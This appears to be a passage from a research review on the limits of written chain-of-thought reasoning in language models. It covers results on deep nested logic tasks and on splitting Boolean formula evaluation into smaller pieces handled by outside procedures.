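*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) gives stronger evidence that written reasoning can be a handicap. In its tests on propositional logic, models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well on broad tasks but did worse on deep ones than models that predicted the answer directly. A simpler task, drawing conclusions along a chain of comparisons, helped explain why, and the paper's theory suggests that written reasoning is fundamentally limited on deep tasks.

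This is consistent with the results on what written steps make possible, because each extra step is also another chance for error. Reasoning helps when the steps are reliable enough, as extended thinking did for Qwen3-32B in DeReLab.

Dividing the evaluation of a nested formula into smaller tasks can make it more reliable. In one experiment, one small model was trained to find the parts of a formula that were ready to evaluate and another to replace them with their values, and the process was repeated until only the answer was left. On Boolean formulas of depth 12, this scored 66.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that answered in one pass. When a single model had to rewrite the whole formula in each round, accuracy fell to zero by depth 8. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* similarly reports that working through a formula's syntax tree piece by piece made greater depths possible,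 though still with errors. In both cases, an outside procedure keeps track of the model's place in the nesting, so the model only has to solve one shallow piece at a time.
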